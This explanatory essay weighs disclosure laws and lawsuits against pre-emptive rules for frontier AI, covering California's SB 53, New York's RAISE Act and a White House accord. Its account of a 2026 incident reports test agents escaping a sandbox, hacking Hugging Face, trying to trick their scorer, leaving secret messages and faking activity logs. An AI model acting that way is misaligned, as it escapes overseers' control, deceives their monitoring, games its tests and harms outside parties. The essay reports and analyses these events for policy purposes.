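# Are transparency requirements and after-the-fact litigation enough to govern advanced AI?

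## The dispute and what "adequate" would mean

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, court decisions and company commitments that determine what AI developers may do and who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the United States, much of the argument in 2025 and 2026 has been about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually define these developers by the amount of computation they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. One view is that the law should require them to disclose how they manage serious risks, and otherwise leave harm to the civil and criminal courts once it occurs. The opposing view is that some harms call for rules that constrain developers before anything goes wrong.

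### The two positions

The case for disclosure and litigation is that nobody yet knows which precautions make a very capable model safe. A legislature that writes particular precautions into law now will probably pick some wrong ones, and companies will go on obeying them long after their engineers know better. The companies have the engineers, the internal test results and the models, so on this view they should choose their own precautions, be required to tell the public what they chose, and be held liable when they chose badly. Much of the law needed to hold them liable already exists, because the ordinary rules on negligence and fraud apply to AI companies as they do to any other. A careful developer whose models hurt nobody has few costs beyond the paperwork.

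House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology (quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). That is a decent argument against Congress drafting technical standards itself, but a weaker one against Congress handing the job to an expert agency, as it does for aircraft and drugs.

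Another argument concerns cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard in place of differing state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate is not very good, because all of it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what a testing rule for frontier models would cost.

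People on the other side mostly want disclosure and lawsuits too, but they dispute that the two together are enough. Courts award damages after the injury, which is too late to help when the victims are dead, or when the damages far exceed what the company is worth. A company with a duty to disclose can describe a danger accurately and go ahead anyway, and it can't report a danger it hasn't noticed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders in mid-September, saying they could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents" and asking for legislation before "true catastrophes occur".

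A week later 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, made a similar plea to Congress. They wrote that they were already working to hold the developers to account under state law but that federal oversight was still urgently needed, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). This carries some weight, since attorneys general bring the state lawsuits and have every reason to emphasize how well their own legal tools work. They aren't disinterested, though, because they also asked for full authority for state officials to enforce any federal protections Congress passes, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

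### Three instruments

A restaurant is a convenient place to see all the legal tools at once.

A **transparency requirement** for AI is a legal duty to publish or report information about a model, its risks or its incidents, without a duty to reach a set level of safety. Similarly, large American restaurant chains must print calorie counts on their menus, but they may still sell a 2,000-calorie burger and let the diner decide whether to eat it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a nearly pure example, a bill that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce. It would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and would bar them from punishing employees who disclose problems.

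If a restaurant poisons a customer, the customer can sue for medical bills and lost wages. This is an example of **ex post liability**, the legal responsibility that courts impose after harm or wrongdoing, through damages, penalties, court orders or punishment. The term covers private lawsuits, suits by a state and criminal prosecutions.

**Pre-emptive regulation** means rules that a business must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm has occurred. A restaurant, for example, needs a health department permit before it opens, and an inspector can close its kitchen over a broken refrigerator even if nobody has fallen ill. For a frontier model, such rules might require a test or an approval, or let an official stop a release.

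These categories overlap somewhat. A duty to file incident reports is a transparency requirement even though the reports come after the event, because the company only has to disclose what happened. A lawsuit can control future conduct if the court issues an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, but a plaintiff has to persuade a judge first, one defendant at a time. An outside audit strengthens disclosure if it checks whether a company's published account is true, but it is part of a pre-emptive rule if a failing grade keeps the model off the market.

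These measures can be combined, as they are for restaurants. The dispute over AI is whether transparency requirements and litigation are enough without permits and inspections.

### Five kinds of harm

The answer depends heavily on what one is worried about. A tool that works well for a poisoned diner may be useless against a slow decline in public health. With AI it helps to keep five kinds of harm apart:

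- *Injury to an individual user.* A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and somebody takes it. There is a victim with a name and usually a record of the conversation, which makes this the most natural case for a private lawsuit.
- *Deliberate misuse by a third party.* A criminal uses a model to write malware or run a fraud. The developer didn't commit the crime, and the person who did may be anonymous, abroad or broke.
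- *Damage done by a model acting without authorisation.* A model under test, or at work for a customer, does something that nobody told it to do, such as breaking into another company's computers. A prosecutor who looks for a person with criminal intent may not find one.
- *Diffuse social harm.* Fake recordings become so common that people stop believing real ones. Millions of people lose a little, and hardly anyone loses enough to sue.
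- *Mass-casualty or irreversible harm.* A model helps somebody release a pathogen, or slips out of human control in a way that nobody can reverse. California's SB 53, a transparency law, puts "catastrophic risk" at, broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The worst cases that people in the field discuss are very much larger.

These overlap. If a model acting without authorisation killed a great many people, for instance, it would be hard both to find a culpable human and to compensate for the deaths.

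### What would count as enough

We can judge whether disclosure and the courts are adequate by asking whether adding a binding rule would prevent enough further harm to justify its burdens. "Adequate" can't mean that no harm ever happens, since no legal system achieves that for cars or ladders.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a type of accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 2% chance of happening each year. Disclosure and the threat of lawsuits lower the chance to 1%, and adding a mandatory testing rule would lower it to 0.5%. The rule then saves an expected $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion), so it is worth having if its total cost, including the cost of mistakes, is less than that. If it costs more, disclosure and litigation are adequate for that accident, even though the accident can still happen. This calculation is much less reliable when the harm is irreversible,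 because a small error in the probability then outweighs everything else in it, and many people would refuse to put a dollar figure on the loss.

Nobody has real figures to put into that calculation for frontier AI, but one can ask five easier questions about each instrument.

One test of adequacy is whether a measure works in time. A stop order can come before the damage, while a jury verdict generally comes years after it. That delay may be tolerable if someone can repair the harm or pay for it.

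Someone has to be able to find out that an incident happened, which model was involved, and what the company knew beforehand. Most of that evidence is on the developer's machines. A regulator who has to approve a model needs much of the same evidence, but earlier.

*Can a court or agency reach the responsible party and make it pay?* The responsible party may be a thief in another country, or a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Such a company has less to fear from the largest harms than their size would suggest, because it can't lose more than it has.

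*Does it change behaviour beforehand?* Liability compensates victims, but the stronger argument for it is that companies take more care when they expect to pay for carelessness. Disclosure makes people safer only if someone reads it and responds in a way the company wants to avoid. Lawsuits and disclosures could follow every incident without preventing any.

*What harm does it do when it errs?* An agency can block a harmless model and prevent whatever good it would have done. A court can punish a careful company or let off a careless one. A published safety document can be wrong and reassure people who ought to worry. Supporters of pre-emptive rules tend to say little about this question, and it is the one on which disclosure usually does best.

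### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, which take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. They had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They escaped it and, between 11 and 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

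No person directed the attack. OpenAI (2026) assessed it with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). On their reading of the agents' logs, the main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked in order to trick it. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. It reported no effect on its own customers' data, products or services.

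This is a very clear case of a model causing damage without authorisation, and both sides can use it. Nobody died, and OpenAI published a report and let outsiders examine the records. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Someone who trusts disclosure and litigation can say that the system is working. A critic can reply that none of this stopped the attack, and that OpenAI could neither disclose nor halt something it didn't know about. The damage was also limited partly because of the target, which no human chose, and Forlini raises the possibility of a similar breach at a bank or a hospital. One incident can't settle the dispute, although Anthropic and Meta have since acknowledged similar incidents, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

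### The White House accord and the positions in late 2026

The federal government's main response so far fits none of the three instruments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord has four layers. First, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives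 the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems the checks find.

Those measures are a fair part of what a pre-emptive rule might contain, but the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty; Trump called it morally binding. It names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish their findings. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that internal teams and outside auditors were due by the end of the year, and the oversight committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

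WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that OpenAI has asked for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a call for a slower pace by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 26 attorneys general want expert federal oversight of safety testing but oppose preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading frontier-safety bill so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A Republican president can still veto the result. The White House prefers working with the companies to regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super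 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Alongside the accord, it has a new Justice Department task force to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes.

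## What transparency laws require and how disclosure is meant to improve safety

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good example of a transparency requirement in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and asked a group of scholars what to do instead. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". That is fair, because the act contains almost no engineering requirements and consists mostly of duties to publish and report.

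### SB 53 step by step

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, so in practice reaching it takes thousands of chips running for months. The company is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

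Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report at each release, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a laboratory with billions in investment but nothing yet to sell could ignore the reporting rules without risking a fine under the act.

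The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion alone would make it. The risk must be foreseeable, and the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes fake videos, most chatbot injuries, and harm from information that people could get in much the same form without a model.

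Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a **frontier AI framework**, a document describing how it manages these risks. The act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including what test results would mark a model as dangerous, what the company would do about such a model, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere). The framework must also cover risks from using the company's models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

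When a large developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include these in the system card, a technical document often published with a model. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The developer must publish the summaries "before, or concurrently with" release, so outsiders may first learn of a danger on the day the model is released.

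A company can also use a model internally for months without releasing it, so large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. How much the office learns depends on how much assessing the company does.

All frontier developers must tell the same office about a **critical safety incident**, which means any of the following:

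1. Somebody gets into, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this leads to a death or a physical injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, turns into actual harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model kills or physically injures somebody.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

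That list is fairly short, and stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody gets hurt. If a model broke into a company's network and did $50 million of damage without injuring anyone, its developer would probably have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymized summary every year from January 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents.

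The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. An employee who alleges retaliation only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees, such as an engineer on an unrelated product who sees something, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

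Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company that counts as large, each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Someone injured by a model has no claim under SB 53, but the act preserves existing rights, so they can still sue for negligence.

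### How New York's law differs

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and four kinds of incident, and much of its text is identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. In the text on the New York State Senate website, that period starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act explicitly creates no private right to sue.

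Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Although the statement is required in advance, a company only has to provide names and addresses, without anyone assessing the model.

The law creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements. This may be the most important difference, since officials could ask for better information without waiting for a new statute. However, the final act dropped the whistleblower protections and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

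### How a document could make a model safer

Disclosure works only if someone reacts to it or the company expects someone to. This can happen in five main ways, which differ in who reacts and how.

Transparency laws are meant to improve safety most directly by making a company's published promises enforceable. Suppose a company's framework promises an outside biosecurity test before every release, and the company skips the test to beat a rival by a week. Without a law like SB 53, critics could complain that the company broke a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue the company for breaking its own framework, and can sue again if the release report gave the impression that the test took place. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a policy proposal from the company that makes the Claude models, adds that a legal duty would stop developers from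 withdrawing these disclosures as their models become more powerful.

A fairly large gap in this approach is that a company can change a promise it no longer likes. SB 53 requires the company to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, but it doesn't require advance notice. Having to explain the change publicly restrains companies somewhat, but one in a hurry may well accept the embarrassment.

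Outsiders can also compare companies and criticise those that lag behind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, predicts a "race to the top" once safety practices are visible, because a company that falls short attracts scrutiny and its competitors have a reason to do better. The report cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. But for this pressure to work, customers, recruits or investors have to care enough to go elsewhere. The report's prediction also applies to practices that companies disclose and somebody verifies. If nobody can check the claims, a company may benefit more from describing its practices well than from improving them.

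Disclosure can help government learn before it legislates, which should make it less likely to write the wrong precautions into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for future regulation without halting AI development. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The usefulness of these reports depends on the officials who read them, and an emergency agency isn't an obvious place to find machine learning experts.

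Disclosure also helps people who sue. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company should have foreseen the danger and failed to take reasonable care. A published risk assessment is a dated record of what the company knew, and the company's framework shows what it thought a careful developer should do. Bommasani and colleagues give tobacco as a cautionary example. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Litigation eventually forced the evidence out, decades after smokers could have used it. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

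The tobacco case is a persuasive example of the harm secrecy can do, but it also suggests a problem with relying on disclosure to provide evidence for lawsuits. A company that expects its risk assessments to be used against it in court has a reason to assess less, or to involve lawyers in writing the assessments. SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't help much if the company never runs the test.

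Finally, employees can report breaches. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal. SB 53 addresses this by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. Similarly, Anthropic wanted a legal ban on lying about compliance so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who report such lies. Employee reporting is perhaps the best of the five routes for detecting breaches that regulators can't see from outside, since the people who ran the tests know whether the published summary is true.

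Disclosing details of a weakness could help an attacker, and a court might decide that a disclosure rule unconstitutionally forces companies to speak. Bommasani and colleagues think these problems are manageable. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and isn't unduly burdensome. A rule requiring developers to publish a contested judgment, such as their estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, would presumably be harder to defend.

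### Why people who disagree about the risk can agree on this

In October 2024, a few weeks after SB 1047 was vetoed, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and ran the AI Futures Project. They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill, but that both were deeply uncertain about where AI was going, and that the public could hardly deliberate about systems it knew nothing about. They worried that an uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when necessary.

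They proposed four measures:

- A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without having to reveal how it got there. A federal body could make the announcement and keep the company anonymous.
- Developers would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow, so that users could tell an intended behaviour from a fault.
- Developers would publish their safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Scientists could criticise these, but no regulator would have to approve them.
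- The law would protect whistleblowers, with the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

SB 53 is weaker than Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal. Public reporting begins when a developer releases a model rather than when it discovers a capability, and what developers tell the government about internal use stays confidential. Developers have to summarize their risk assessments, but they don't have to argue that the model is safe or publish the principles they train it on. Only the whistleblower chapter comes close to the proposal.

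People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still support a transparency law. For example, one legislator might think there is a 1% chance that next year's models could guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen, while another might put it at 40% (both numbers are invented). They would probably disagree about a rule that holds back releases, because the first would see a large burden with almost no benefit and the second would see a small burden that protects against a serious risk. But both could vote to make developers publish their test results, and each might expect the results to persuade the other. If disclosure turns out to be less useful than they expected, the only harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

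Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2025. It wrote that people disagree about whether and when models could cause a catastrophe, and that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need further regulation. It opposed rigid government standards because methods for testing models go out of date within months. Its proposal would have covered only the largest developers, possibly those with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic said openly that its own safety policy was similar to the framework it wanted the law to require. Such a law would therefore require little new work from Anthropic while binding competitors who published less, which gives Anthropic an interest in the proposal but doesn't make its argument wrong.

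The coalition for disclosure also includes Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has called for more transparency in managing AI risks, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. But the coalition's breadth is weak evidence that disclosure is enough, because its members may disagree about what should follow. Anthropic itself called for "interim steps" while industry and governments worked out safety standards.

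The bargain also depends on timing, because evidence can settle the two legislators' disagreement only if it arrives early enough for them to pass a law before the disaster. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the federal government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues use this history to show that regulation and innovation can coexist, but they also warn that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

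### The developer sets its own standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds and precautions but lets the developer decide what they are. Suppose one company holds back any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen, and another holds back only models that raise it twentyfold. Both comply with the act if they do what they wrote. The legislature more or less admitted this when it wrote in its findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

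Companies also have some incentive to promise less, because one that commits to twelve specific tests can break the law in twelve ways but could hardly break it by promising only "appropriate testing". Public criticism pushes companies to be more specific, and so might the prospect of a jury asking why a framework was so vague. It isn't clear which pressure is greater.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "foundational but limited". The principles come from one framework for governing AI over its life cycle, so the score may not persuade readers who don't share that framework.

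The study that SB 53 was supposed to follow is a better guide to what the act lacks. In it, Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify" and described transparency as often insufficient without some way of checking it. They gave the examples of tobacco and oil, where ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. For AI, they recommended independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. SB 53 requires disclosure but little verification. A large developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators and report the extent of their involvement, but it can truthfully report that there was none.

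The act's only remedy against a developer that breaks these rules is a fine, though employees who suffer retaliation have separate remedies. If a company's published assessment shows that its new model is dangerous but its framework permits release, SB 53 gives no official the power to delay the launch.

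## Whether disclosure has been complete, accurate and useful

SB 53 had been in force for only a little over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A watchdog had already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and state officials later said that nobody had to report the attack. Measurements of how much AI companies publish cover a longer period, before the law took effect.

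### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that has scored AI companies since 2023 on 100 indicators of openness. Roughly a third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. The rest cover the model itself, including its risks, and what happens once people use it. The researchers collect what each company discloses, score it, and let the company respond. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report these results for the first three editions:

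| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Some of the fall in scores in 2025 comes from a change in the test rather than from companies disclosing less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators that year and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place with 14 points.

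Disclosure rose in 2024 because the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and the companies used the reports to release new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The improvement lasted only a year. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers in 2025, had disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but then stopped.

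These results are a modest test of the "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues predicted. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, public comparison sets only a fairly low minimum for disclosure. But the scores predate SB 53, so they don't show that legal duties fail. They could equally support the case that legal duties are necessary.

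The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that its models are less dangerous than Anthropic's. The most useful finding for safety is probably that companies publish plenty of test results, but often with too little about the method for anybody to repeat the test. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer.

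### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 can improve safety most directly by making a company's own promises enforceable, and a dispute over one such promise arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out danger levels and the safeguards for each.

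The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had violated the framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

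OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, which it said this model hadn't shown. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

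OpenAI's defence may be correct, but it shows how much control a developer keeps over a legally binding promise. OpenAI wrote the rule and published its interpretation alongside the model the rule was supposed to restrain. It also ran the tests that decided whether the rule applied, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests and expert judgment. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an ambiguous framework makes that exemption easier to claim.

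California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has apparently announced no finding since. The public therefore cannot tell whether the state examined the complaint and rejected it or never took it up.

The argument resumed in July, when Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). This doesn't prove him right about February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a different model. Critics also argued that the July models had reached "critical", the level at which OpenAI's framework commits it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't directly say whether they had. Johnston acknowledged that the company could argue they hadn't, because the definition refers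 to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in the July attack may not have been severe enough.

Disclosure was of some use here, since outsiders could compare OpenAI's promise with its release only because the company had published both. But nobody with authority has publicly said who was right, and the model stayed on sale in the meantime.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

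SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the act defines in four ways. The July attack is a good example to consider because it is close to what most people would imagine the phrase to mean.

Two of the definitions, interference with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, apply only if somebody is killed or physically injured. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported any injury, so neither definition applies.

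Another definition is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk very well. But nobody was hurt, and although the act counts intangible property such as stolen code, nothing made public suggests that four private repositories and the clean-up came near its $1 billion threshold. A risk normally materializes when the feared thing happens, so it would seem strained for a lawyer to argue that a risk of $1 billion in damage "materialized" when the actual damage was much smaller.

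The remaining definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer, doesn't need an injury or a dollar amount, but it has three conditions:

- *The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.* The outside investigators found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs is deceptive, and misleading whoever reads them is the obvious purpose.
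- *It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".* OpenAI was running an evaluation, but one that measured hacking skill. "This behavior" in the act means deceiving the developer, which the test wasn't designed to provoke. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text is narrower than that.
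- *The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".* Hundreds of agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the same skills might do far more damage at a bank. On the other side, they were after information about a test, and the act doesn't explain what the risk must have increased from.

So a report wasn't clearly required, though there is a reasonable argument that it was under the deception definition. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He probably hadn't seen the full evidence about the logs, because the outside investigators published their findings 16 days later. If the attack did qualify, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by about 5 August.

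Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance is hard for outsiders to check because the developer initially decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting, and any report it files goes to the state in confidence. New York's law will have much the same gap when it takes effect, unless its new office adds reporting requirements.

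On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen the law. It wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This describes the July attack almost exactly. The requirement would also apply whether or not anybody was injured, which is an improvement.

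A developer can monitor its models without reporting what it finds, and can report to the state without telling the public. A definition that depends on a third party would also leave out agents that break into the developer's own systems, although OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protection against models getting around internal security controls.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. One journalist saw OpenAI's request to toughen the law as convenient, because it let the company advertise how capable its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint. The journalist may be right, but the request is still significant because the company best placed to know what the law missed thought the gap was worth closing.

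### Who learned what, and when

The order of events shows how much of the disclosure depended on OpenAI noticing something and then choosing to publish it. Some entries below are only allegations from California's lawsuit and are labeled as such.

- **May 2026.** The behaviour that led to the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment, by the company's own later account in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Agents also hijacked a German website that month. Reuters tied OpenAI to this only in September, according to Mission Local.
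- **June.** OpenAI's models got non-public data from Australian government websites, California alleges in its complaint, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
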